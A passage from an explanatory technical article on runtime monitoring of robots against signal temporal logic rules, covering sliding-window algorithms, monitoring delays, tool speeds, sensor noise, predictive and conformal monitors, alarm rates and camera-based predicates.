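3. Remove the candidate at the front if it has left the window.
4. Read off the front candidate, which is the minimum.

With the bedroom distances 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and a window of three samples, the queue holds (1.0), then (0.6), (0.4), (0.4, 0.7) and finally (0.4, 0.7, 0.9). At the next step 0.4 leaves the window, and 0.7 becomes the minimum unless the new sample is smaller.

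Each sample enters the queue once and leaves at most once, so the average work per step doesn't depend on the length of the window. Lemire proves that tracking the minimum and maximum together takes at most $3n$ comparisons for $n$ samples and that the two queues hold at most $w+1$ entries. The limit on comparisons applies to the whole run, so a single step can still be slow. If the robot has been moving away from the bedroom for 60 steps and then turns back sharply, the new sample may have to clear the whole queue. The delay hardly matters with windows of this size, but an engineer with a strict time limit per step should plan for the slowest step.

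### How nested windows delay the verdict

Many monitors don't compute intervals. They wait until every sample that could affect the result has arrived and then report the exact robustness. Yamaguchi and colleagues call the length of this wait the temporal depth $H$ of the formula. For a predicate it is 0, negation leaves it unchanged, and "and" takes the larger depth of its two parts. Each time window adds its upper end:

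$$H(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) = H(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) = b + H(\varphi).$$

A monitor therefore waits only for the longest of several side-by-side windows, but the lengths of nested windows add up. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) monitor a simulated incubator with the rule that whenever the temperature falls to its minimum during a 30-second window, it must recover within 360 seconds. The depth is 30 + 360 = 390 seconds, so a monitor that waits for the exact value reports on each moment six and a half minutes later.

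RTAMT, a library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, handles the wait by rewriting the formula in the past tense. "If a request arrives, a grant follows within 5 steps" becomes "if a request arrived 5 steps ago, a grant has arrived since". The monitor can evaluate this from stored samples, but its verdict still concerns a request made 5 steps earlier. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) accepts only past-tense rules, such as "the robot has been at the charger at some point in the last 60 steps", which a monitor can check at every step without delay.

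A monitor can reach a verdict before a rule's full depth has elapsed. Yüksel and Aksaray's docking rule, $F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,\text{charger}$, has a depth of 160 steps. If the robot docks at step 30 and stays, the rule is satisfied at step 40. If the robot hasn't completed a full 10-step stay and is away from the charger at step 150, the rule is already violated, because any stay that could still count must include that step. A monitor that waits for the exact robustness reports both results at step 160.

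In simulation, early verdicts also save computing time. Deshmukh and colleagues checked a limit on overshoot in 1,000 simulated runs of a diesel engine model. The monitor stopped 801 of them early, which cut the total running time from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. With a version of the rule that never allowed an early stop, monitoring added less than 0.2% to that time.

### What current tools can do

Thomsen and colleagues compared the speed of their own library, MSTLO, with that of RTAMT on a laptop. MSTLO can report delayed robustness, an early yes-or-no verdict or the interval of possible robustness values, while RTAMT reports only delayed robustness. The times are averages per sample, in microseconds (millionths of a second).

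| Formula | MSTLO, delayed | MSTLO, early yes/no | MSTLO, interval | RTAMT, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time window | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
| "Always" over 1,000 steps, containing "eventually" over 100 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 469 | 4.8 |
| "Until" over 1,000 steps | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2,730 | 218 |

All of these are fast enough for a robot that chooses ten actions per second, since even 2,730 microseconds is less than 3% of the 100 milliseconds available. At 500 samples per second, each sample allows only 2 milliseconds, and the interval monitor for "until" would fall behind. Thomsen and colleagues attribute part of MSTLO's lead to RTAMT's heavier use of Python. Yamaguchi and colleagues report about 0.5 milliseconds per sample for RTAMT's slowest configuration and say its C++ version is roughly ten times as fast as its Python version.

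On the nested formula, the interval takes about 1,600 times as much computation as delayed robustness. The queue discards values that can no longer affect the result, but when two intervals overlap, MSTLO can't discard either. Deshmukh and colleagues keep separate queues for the lower and upper ends, so some of this extra computation may be specific to MSTLO. If the only purpose is to stop the robot after a violation, the early yes-or-no verdict is the better choice because it is available before the full window has passed and, on the two formulas with time windows, takes no more computation than the delayed value.

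The monitor's own computation is only part of the delay on a robot. The tool presented in *SENTIL* (2026) monitored a simulated self-driving car at 500 samples per second. It processed a typical sample in 0.64 milliseconds and 99% of samples in less than 1.83 milliseconds. But detecting a violation took an average of 2.1 milliseconds from the sensor reading, because the data also had to travel over a network and be unpacked.

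*STLCG++* (2025), by contrast, evaluates complete traces, many time steps at once. It also computes gradients, so it can be used to train a controller or optimise a planned path. The paper reports tests on batches of eight traces with up to 512 steps. On a graphics processor, the computing time stayed nearly constant as the traces grew longer, except for one formula, and was generally shorter than with the older STLCG, which processes a trace step by step.

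This speed takes a lot of memory. According to *ScanSTL* (2026), if the windows grow with the trace, storage in STLCG++ grows with the square of the trace length for "always" and "eventually", and with the cube for "until". For a 512-step trace, cubic growth means storing 134 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte at 4 bytes each. *ScanSTL* describes a method that keeps the parallel evaluation and the gradients, but whose storage grows only linearly with trace length.

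Another approach builds the monitor into the control program. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) writes nested STL rules in Lustre, a programming language for control software, so that the monitor runs in step with the program and reports one of three verdicts. A model checker can also analyse the code before deployment. This helps with conventional control software, but the resulting proof would not cover a VLA.

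### Between the samples

All these verdicts are based only on the recorded samples, so a monitor can miss a short visit to the bedroom that falls between two of them. Both RTAMT and the method of Deshmukh and colleagues assume that a signal keeps its last value until the next sample arrives, as if the robot stood still and then jumped.

A speed limit can rule out such visits, and it also shows how close the robot can have come. Let $v$ be its top speed and $\Delta$ the time between samples. If it is $b_1$ metres from the bedroom at one sample and $b_2$ metres at the next, it can't have come closer in between than

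$$\frac{b_1 + b_2 - v\Delta}{2}.$$

The home robot's closest pair of consecutive samples are 0.6 m and 0.4 m from the bedroom. If it can travel at most 0.8 m in one sampling period, it may have come closer than 0.4 m between samples, and we can only be sure that it stayed at least 0.1 m away.

Faster sampling makes this loss small. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested RTAMT on a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a top speed of 0.22 m/s. At ten samples per second, the robot moves at most 2.2 cm between samples, so it can get at most 1.1 cm closer to a room than the nearer of the two samples shows.

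The charger rule is less sensitive to gaps, because a single sample at the charger is enough to satisfy it. A gap can still cause a false alarm by hiding a short visit, but it can't make the monitor report a visit that never happened.

### Sensor noise

Noise affects both rules. If each distance may be wrong by up to $\eta$, the monitor can widen each sample's interval from $[v,v]$ to $[v-\eta,\,v+\eta]$, where $v$ is again the measured margin, and apply the same recursion. With $\eta = 0.1$ m, the completed five-sample trace scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so the robot kept the rule at the sampled moments. With $\eta = 0.25$ m, the score lies between −0.05 and 0.45, and because the run is over, the verdict will stay undecided.

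Gaps and noise add up. For a rule to stay out of a region, it is enough that every measured distance satisfies

$$\text{measured distance} > \eta + \frac{v\Delta}{2}.$$

At any moment, the nearest sample is at most half a period away, so the robot can be at most $v\Delta/2$ closer than it was at that sample, and measurement error can add up to $\eta$. The formula for two neighbouring samples is less strict. In the five-sample trace, it allows errors of just under 0.1 m, about half what the robustness score of 0.2 seemed to allow.

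A larger margin causes more false alarms. If the only route to the charger passes 0.15 m from the bedroom and the required margin is 0.2 m, the monitor can't clear any run that takes this route, however well the robot drives. The owner then needs better sensors, faster sampling or a different rule.

The margin also protects only while the error stays within the assumed bound, and many sensors have no strict maximum error. If the error has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding $\eta$ at each step, it has about a 6% chance of doing so at least once in 60 steps. When a neural network computes the distance from camera images, the error may have no known bound.

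In a simulator, a developer can monitor the position error directly because the true position is available. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the Toyota robot separate rules for the whole system and for its perception, path planner and motor control. When they deliberately broke the planner, the planner's rule failed before the collision rule, which pointed to the cause. Their perception rule required the error to drop below 0.1 m at least once every 5 seconds. That is a reasonable way to ignore brief glitches, but it doesn't justify a noise margin of 0.1 m, because such a margin requires the error to stay below 0.1 m at every sample.

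## How can a monitor warn before a violation happens?

A correct verdict can come too late to be useful. In the ShieldVLA example, a robot is 0.4 m from the bedroom but needs 0.6 m to stop, yet a monitor that uses only the trace so far reports "undecided" until the robot crosses the threshold. In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems*, Han, Li and Yin instead count a rule as violated as soon as braking can no longer prevent the violation.

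With a deadline, the delay can be much longer. The home robot has to get within 0.5 m of the charger by step 60 and moves at most 0.2 m per step. Suppose at step 39 it is 4.9 m away along the shortest route that avoids the bedroom. It would have to cover more than 4.4 m, but it can cover at most 4.2 m in the remaining 21 steps. A monitor that uses only the trace can't detect the violation until step 60.

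To warn earlier, a monitor needs information about how the robot moves. It can use a dynamics model, which describes what the robot can do, or a forecast learned from past runs, which describes what the robot usually does.

### Working backwards from the deadline

With a dynamics model $f$, one can compute the states from which the robot can still meet the rule. At step 60, it must be less than 0.5 m from the charger. At step 59, it must be less than 0.7 m away, because one step can close the gap, and at step 58 less than 0.9 m. In general, a robot that hasn't docked yet can still make it at step $k$ if its distance satisfies

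$$c_k < 0.5 + 0.2\,(60-k).$$

Each of these feasible sets follows from the next one by the same operation. If $S$ is the set for step $k+1$, the robot must be in a state $x$ at step $k$ from which some action $u$ leads into $S$:

$$\Upsilon(S) = \{x : f(x,u) \in S \text{ for some action } u\}.$$

The computer does this work before the run. The monitor then only looks up whether the current state is in the set for the current step, and raises an alarm if it isn't.

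The right feasible set also depends on what has already happened, since a robot that docked at step 10 no longer has to stay near the charger. Nested rules need a more detailed record. In a longer journal version under the same title, Han, Li and Yin (2026) record whether each basic condition in the formula held at each past step, and compute a separate feasible set for every record that could still lead to success. They prove that the resulting monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations.

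One of their examples is a robot that must visit one region within 6 seconds, and also reach another within 6 seconds and stay there for 2 more. In one run, the monitor raised the alarm at the start because the robot was too far away. In another, it raised the alarm after 4 seconds. Another example is a vehicle that must stop in a target zone. Its feasible sets are slanted because the vehicle may go fast only while it is far from the zone.

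In the worst case, the number of precomputed records doubles with every time step for each condition. Yüksel and Aksaray's docking rule (reach the charger within 150 steps and stay for 10) covers 160 steps, so the worst case is more than $10^{48}$ records. A counter for the length of the current stay would be enough for this rule, but Han and colleagues leave general simplifications to future work. Rules without nesting are easier because the older method that Han and colleagues build on can handle them with a number of sets that grows with the number of sub-rules but not with the length of the run.

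Their alarm means that no action can still prevent a violation, so it can only help someone limit the damage. To leave the robot $m$ steps to respond, the monitor must warn while the robot is still inside the feasible set. In $m$ steps the robot can move $0.2m$ metres further from the charger while the limit shrinks by the same amount, so the monitor needs a margin of $0.4m$ metres. For three steps, that is 1.2 metres. If the home robot was driving directly away from the charger before step 39, an alarm with this margin would have sounded at step 36. But it would also sound in runs where the robot would have turned back by itself.

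The proof also assumes an exact model and an exactly known state. If a carpet slows the robot to 0.15 m per step, its true limit at step 39 is 3.65 m, but the monitor still uses 4.7 m. A robot 4 m away cannot arrive in time, but the monitor raises no alarm. For nonlinear dynamics, Han and colleagues approximate the sets on a grid, which adds another source of error.

Checking the model during the run helps, and *Predictive Varanus* (2026) does this for LTL rules about events. Its model lists the possible sequences of events, and the monitor reaches verdicts earlier by considering only those sequences. If an event occurs that the model rules out, the monitor reports this separately from a rule violation, so the operator learns that the model is wrong.

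Even with a perfect model, "feasible" means only that some sequence of actions would satisfy the rule, and the learned controller may not take those actions. When FLaRe drove to the bedroom to find an alarm clock, this kind of monitor would have reported "feasible" until the robot could no longer stop.

### Forecasting the rest of the run

In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), Lindemann, Qin and colleagues train a neural network on past runs to predict the system's remaining states from those observed so far. The monitor appends the forecast to the observed trace and computes the robustness of the combined trace.

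A forecast can be wrong, so the monitor needs an estimate of how large the error could be. Conformal prediction computes this estimate from calibration runs that were left out of the network's training data. Suppose there are 99 calibration runs, the monitor forecasts at step 20, and the user accepts an error level $\delta$ of 5%.

1. Cut each calibration run off at step 20, forecast the rest, and compute the predicted robustness.
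2. Subtract the run's actual robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position
$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95,$$
where $K$ is the number of calibration runs and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.3 m. During a new run, the monitor subtracts 0.3 from the predicted robustness. A prediction of 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm. A prediction of 0.2 gives −0.1, so the monitor raises an alarm, although the forecast shows the robot keeping the rule. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative bound of this kind triggers a safety override.

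If the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds however poor the network is, because larger errors lead to a larger deduction. A 5% error level requires at least 19 calibration runs, because with 18 the formula would use the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist.

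Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. The lower bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that passed the monitor's check kept the rule. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, each with two rules and 200 calibration runs. The bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 runs, depending on the controller and the rule. At most two runs in 100 passed the check and then broke the rule.

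When the rule changes, the network can stay the same because it predicts states, not whether a particular rule will hold. Only the errors need recomputing, and the stored calibration runs are enough for that.

A second version of the method puts an error bound around the predicted state at every future step, then computes the worst robustness within those bounds. This shows which part of the rule is at risk and when, but it needs more data because it divides the 5% among all the future steps. With 40 steps left, it needs at least 799 calibration runs. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this division by rescaling the errors at different steps to make them comparable and ranking each run by its largest rescaled error.

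### What the 95% refers to

The 95% guarantee is an average over new runs that resemble the calibration runs, so the bound may be less reliable for the run in progress. For example, if the forecasts always fail in rooms with glass doors, and 5% of runs take place in such rooms, the bound could be wrong in all of those runs and still hold in 95% of runs overall.

The 95% rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, as Lindemann and colleagues point out. The true rate varies from one set of 99 runs to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

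The guarantee also doesn't establish what fraction of violations the monitor will catch. If 1% of runs break the rule, a monitor could miss all of them and still satisfy the guarantee, because its bound would be wrong in only 1% of runs. To guarantee that the monitor catches 95% of failures, we have to calibrate it on failed runs alone. That takes at least 19 failures, or about 1,900 runs at a failure rate of 1%.

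The calculation covers one forecast, made at step 20, but a monitor that repeats it at every step has many chances to be wrong in the same run. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) distinguish a bound that holds at one randomly chosen moment from a stronger one that holds throughout an episode. Their monitor must also calibrate distances estimated from camera images. Ranking each calibration run by its worst error at any step is one way to get the stronger guarantee, but it usually means a larger deduction.

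### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *WATCH* (2025) explains this intuitively as a data distribution that doesn't change over time. New furniture, a worn wheel or an updated controller can break the assumption.

The monitor's own interventions can also make its calibration data unrepresentative. Suppose the calibration runs show a robot that nobody interrupted, and an alarm now makes it slow down. Every later forecast in that run concerns a slowed robot, which the calibration runs don't contain. Stopping the robot also removes evidence, because nobody can then observe whether it would have entered the bedroom. The riskiest runs therefore provide no forecast error for the next calibration.

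People nearby may react to the change as well. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pedestrians crossing in front of a car. Recordings of how they cross when the car is slow are poor evidence of what they do when it accelerates. The car's plan and the correct error bound therefore depend on each other.

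Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much less reliable an error bound can become when behaviour changes. The bound was supposed to hold 90% of the time. They used 192 recorded transitions of a physical Franka robot arm and a fixed model that predicts features of the next camera image. They resampled the recordings so that large movements, which the model predicts less well, were rare in calibration and common in the test.

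| Shift towards large movements | Ordinary calibration | Reweighted calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% |

Reweighting corrects the ranking by counting some calibration samples more than others. If a kind of movement is three times as common in use as in calibration, each such sample counts three times. Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, so they needed no outcomes from the new setting. Under the strongest shift, the 500 weighted samples gave only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 made better use of the samples, but the bound then held only 83.8% of the time.

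Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, apply the same kind of weighting to STL robustness, for formulas learned from data. The weights are a weakness because, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes, such ratios are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data, which would include camera images. Mittal and Gupta also assume that the same action in the same state still has the same effect. This can hold when the controller changes, but not when the floor becomes wet. Their guarantee covers predictions one step ahead, not whole traces.

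Zhao and colleagues allow any change up to a stated size $\varepsilon$. They can measure it by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. The position in the ranking then becomes

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

With 99 runs, a 5% error level and a shift of 0.03, the monitor uses the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. With a shift of 0.05, it would need the 100th, which doesn't exist. More runs wouldn't help, because no finite bound exists once the shift reaches the error level.

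Even a small physical change can exceed that limit. Zhao and colleagues simulated a drone swarm whose reference speed fell from 6 to 5.9, and estimated a shift $\varepsilon$ of 0.172. A correction was still possible because their target was 80%. With 500 calibration runs, it meant using the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st. In repeated tests, the corrected bound held slightly more than 80% of the time. With a 90% target, the method would have given no bound. The correction also requires knowing $\varepsilon$. They estimated it from 500 runs under the new conditions, but anyone who has those runs could recalibrate on them instead.

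Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrate after every change of plan and widen the bound in advance to cover the next change. Suppose the current bound on a pedestrian's position is 0.3 m, and the planned change in the car's actions can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 m. The next plan then uses 0.5 m until new data arrive. The method requires a known limit on how strongly people react, which is hard to establish. By their formula, each update also needs at least 600 runs for a 5% error level that holds with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set. The car fixes its actions before each episode, so the method doesn't cover an alarm that interrupts a run.

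Even if nobody can bound the shift, a monitor may still be able to detect it. When nothing has changed, a new forecast error exceeds all 99 calibration errors only 1% of the time. Several such errors in a short period are strong evidence of a shift, and *WATCH* bases its monitoring on this kind of evidence. However, the warning comes only after the robot has finished the runs that produced these errors.

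### How many alarms are real?

Suppose 1% of runs would break the rule, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 5% of the others. In 10,000 runs, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that would break the rule and falsely flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

The better the controller, the worse this ratio becomes, even though the monitor is the same:

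| Runs that would break the rule | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Safety training that makes violations rarer also makes each alarm less likely to be real. If 1% of runs fail, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of good runs to just under 1% for half of its alarms to be real.

The 5% error level in conformal prediction limits how often the lower bound is too optimistic, not how often the monitor raises a false alarm. False alarms come from the deduction. The home robot's five-sample trace had a robustness of 0.2, so with a deduction of 0.3, the monitor would have raised an alarm even if its forecast had been perfect. The false-alarm rate has to be measured separately, on runs that went well.

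*Learn then Bet* (2026) treats the two kinds of error separately in monitors for AI agents that use software tools. It looks for rules that rarely fire in runs that need no intervention and fire persistently in runs that do. One such rule fires when the agent repeats an action and the tool call fails. A robot monitor could similarly wait for several low forecasts in a row, which would filter out brief errors but shorten the warning time.

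Another option is to raise an alarm only when a second detector agrees. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 78% of the alarms would be real, and the two together would still catch 90% of failures. The gain would be smaller if both relied on the same position estimate, because they would often be wrong together.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. On a home robot that makes 20 runs a day, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a day and a real one every five days. The owner may not mind if each alarm only slows the robot for a few seconds, but will probably switch the monitor off if every alarm ends the task.

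## How can a monitor check a rule when the robot has only camera images?

The monitors described so far start from numbers such as the robot's distance to the charger. A simulator provides these numbers directly. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that lists the quantities a simulator exposes and runs STL monitors on them. For an arm that has to put a bowl in a drawer and close it, the rules use the drawer's position, the force of every contact (below 140 N) and the wrist's torque commands (within 12 Nm over the last second).

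On a physical arm, the control software still has the torque commands, but usually no sensor measures how far the drawer is open or whether the gripper is holding the bowl. The camera supplies hundreds of thousands of pixel values, but none of them is the margin in a predicate such as $c < 0.5$. Another program must determine from the image whether each predicate holds before a monitor can apply a temporal formula.

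### Three ways to get a predicate from an image

The monitor traditionally estimates the state first. An object detector finds the cup and the gripper, a depth estimate places them in space, and a short function decides whether the cup is in the gripper. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses hand-written functions to derive "on", "under" and "in hand" from the geometry of a scene. Margins computed this way are in metres, so an engineer can check them with a tape measure. However, each new concept may need a new module. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that a system with a detector for "holding" may need another for "dropping", with its own errors.

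A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images, so adding a new predicate takes only a new question. But the model's accuracy depends heavily on the question. In an experiment with a Franka arm in *SkillWrapper* (2025), a VLM was always right about whether a mug was full or a plate was dirty, but only 60% accurate on "holding" and "gripper empty".

A single image may also contain too little information. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o whether two simulated robots were failing to close a box. Given one image, the model reported a failure in every run, including the successful ones. Given a video of the run so far, it correctly reported no failure in 91% of the successful runs.

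GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. In that time, the Toyota robot that Yamaguchi and colleagues simulated could drive about 3 m. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a slow diagnosis can lead to the collision it should prevent. Smaller models on a local graphics processor are much faster. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues built one for this purpose that needs about 0.2 seconds, in which the Toyota robot could drive about 4 cm.

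Choosing a model for a monitor requires checking how early it warns of danger, as well as how accurately it labels single frames. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues had three VLMs label 34,912 recorded moments of robot navigation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the most accurate overall, but InternVL was better at early warning in several configurations.

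The third way, which Kapoor and colleagues propose, is to compare what the camera sees with reference images.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) relies on pre-trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. A monitor works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a concept, such as an object that the gripper has not grasped.
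2. The encoder turns each reference image into an embedding $z_g$.
3. During the run, the same encoder turns each camera image into an embedding $z_t$, and the monitor computes the distance to the nearest reference, $\delta(z_t) = \min_g \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert$.
4. The predicate holds if this distance is at most a threshold $\epsilon$, and its margin is $\epsilon - \delta(z_t)$.
5. The temporal operators then combine the margins as in STL.

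Kapoor and colleagues give an example with the rule "the object is always ungrasped" and a threshold of 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest reference | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Margin | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −0.018 and the trace violates the rule at frame 15, when the gripper grasps the object. (The paper prints −0.019, probably because the distances are rounded.)

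This margin is measured in distance between embeddings, not in centimetres. With the straight-line distance used in this example, the verdict would stay the same if every embedding moved by less than 0.018. But nobody knows in advance how far switching on a lamp would move an embedding.

The threshold decides what counts as similar. Kapoor and colleagues choose it from labelled runs, and one of their two methods maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of frames marked true that really are true, and recall is the share of truly true frames that the predicate marks. With $TP$ correct detections, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ misses,

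$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The other method uses conformal prediction. For each calibration run, it finds the largest distance at which the concept still held. It then ranks these distances and picks a high one as the threshold. At the paper's 10% error level, the predicate has at least a 90% chance of missing no relevant frame in a new run from the same source.

In a simulated driving task, the conformal threshold raised the recall of "at the goal" from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered its precision from 0.87 to 0.79, so about one in five frames counted as an arrival were wrong. Whether high recall is safer depends on the formula, although Kapoor and colleagues treat it as the safer choice. A loose threshold for "in the bedroom" causes false alarms when the rule is "never enter the bedroom", but if the rule is "reach the charger", a loose threshold for "at the charger" can make the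 monitor report success when the robot hasn't arrived.

### Five episodes from real robots

Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on DROID, a large collection of recordings from physical robot arms. They chose five episodes with two to four phases each and compared ETL with Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter VLM.

| | ETL | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.813 | 0.390 |
| Agreement with the labels | 94.0% | 56.7% |
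| Phases in the correct order | 4 of 5 episodes | 2 of 5 episodes |

With only five episodes, getting four right is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also favoured ETL, whose encoder came from a video model trained on DROID. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small general-purpose model from 2024, and it had to judge phases from individual frames, which GPT-4o also did badly. Even so, Qwen2-VL-2B scored slightly higher than ETL on the episode with four phases (0.585 against 0.531). The result shows that ETL can work on real images, but it is weak evidence of how ETL compares with current VLMs.

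Another test used 15 DROID episodes in which the robot grasps an object and then releases it. ETL found the right order in all 15, but its "release" predicate had a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.162 and 16.3% agreement with the labels. These figures imply that the predicate was true in nearly every frame. Because every episode contained the same order, a predicate that was always true would also have given the right result in all 15.

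The "release" predicate failed because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. The labels define "release" as an open gripper after an earlier hold, and no single image shows what happened earlier. The formula $F(\text{hold} \wedge F\,\text{open})$ can supply this history instead, because it requires a hold and then an open gripper, and each is visible in a single frame. The monitor may not need the camera to detect "open", because Kapoor and colleagues took these labels from the gripper's position readings.

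### Correct logic, wrong predicate

Suppose a robot must keep holding a cup until the cup is on the table, written $\text{holding}\ U\ \text{on table}$. The robot follows this rule, but at step 1 its arm hides the cup from the camera, so the "holding" predicate comes out false.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is holding the cup | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Holding" according to the camera | yes | no | yes | no |
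| Cup is on the table | no | no | no | yes |
| Correct verdict | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| Monitor's verdict | undecided | violated | violated | violated |

The monitor applies the formula correctly, but one wrong input makes its verdict wrong for the rest of the run. The opposite error hides a violation. If the robot drops the cup but "holding" stays true until the camera detects a different cup on the table, the monitor reports "satisfied".

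Small per-frame error rates add up over a run. If an "in the bedroom" predicate is wrongly true in 1% of frames, independently, a monitor for "never enter the bedroom" reports a violation in $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or 45%, of 60-frame runs that never enter the room. With the same error rate for "at the charger", a monitor for "reach the charger" reports success in 45% of 60-frame runs that never get there.

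If errors were independent between frames, requiring three consecutive "bedroom" frames would cut false violations to about 0.006%, but it would also delay detection by two frames and miss visits shorter than three frames. Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a mirror that reflects the bedroom can make the predicate wrong for many frames in a row.

Training can also make predictions steadier. Ajith and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to name the current phase of a task, and the model's label changed without reason at a rate of 15.2%. When they trained it on every frame in a window and penalised inconsistent predictions, the rate fell to 5.0%.

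A monitor can also include uncertainty in its verdict. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) studies how to do this when a monitor cannot tell certain events apart. In the cup example, the perception software could mark "holding" as unknown at step 1, and the monitor would then track both possibilities. At step 3 it still could not determine whether the rule was satisfied or violated.

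A monitor can settle such cases using knowledge about the world. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022) lets a monitor use assumptions about the system when its inputs are missing or imprecise. If a dropped cup can't be back in the gripper one step later, the robot must have been holding it at step 1, so the verdict is "satisfied".

Not every fault in the data affects every rule. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for working out which rules are unaffected when states are repeated, lost, swapped or altered. For the rule "do not enter region 2 before visiting region 1", repeating a frame does not change the verdict, but swapping two neighbouring frames can reverse it.

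### Failure detectors without a written rule

Many monitors check for signs that the robot is failing at its task instead of evaluating predicates. Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, combines two such checks.

Sentinel compares the controller's successive plans. Suppose the controller predicts 16 actions, carries out eight and then predicts another 16, so that the two predictions overlap for eight actions. If the earlier one passes an obstacle on the left and the later one on the right, the controller may be about to hit it. Because the controller samples its actions, two predictions can differ by chance, so Sentinel draws a batch each time and compares the distributions. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total is higher than in 95% of successful calibration runs.

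The other check gives a VLM the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. This check is slow, but a lack of progress is usually less urgent than erratic movement.

In the box-closing simulation, the consistency check caught 99% of erratic failures and the video check caught 77%. When robots steadily did the wrong thing, the consistency check caught only 44%, but the two together caught 93%. On a physical robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Calibration for that test used only 10 successful runs, which is too few for a conformal guarantee of at most 5% false alarms.

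Simpler signals can also predict failure, but some work only for certain controllers. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested three controllers in simulation and measured each signal's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
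| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Jerky movement | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Gupta concludes that no single monitor works universally, but reversals of direction were informative for all three controllers. Speed violations scored low because they barely predict task failure. A speed check is still useful when the rule is a speed limit, because it measures what the rule limits. The controllers were small, with 38 to 262 million parameters compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. Gupta also computed the signals over whole runs, after the outcome was known.

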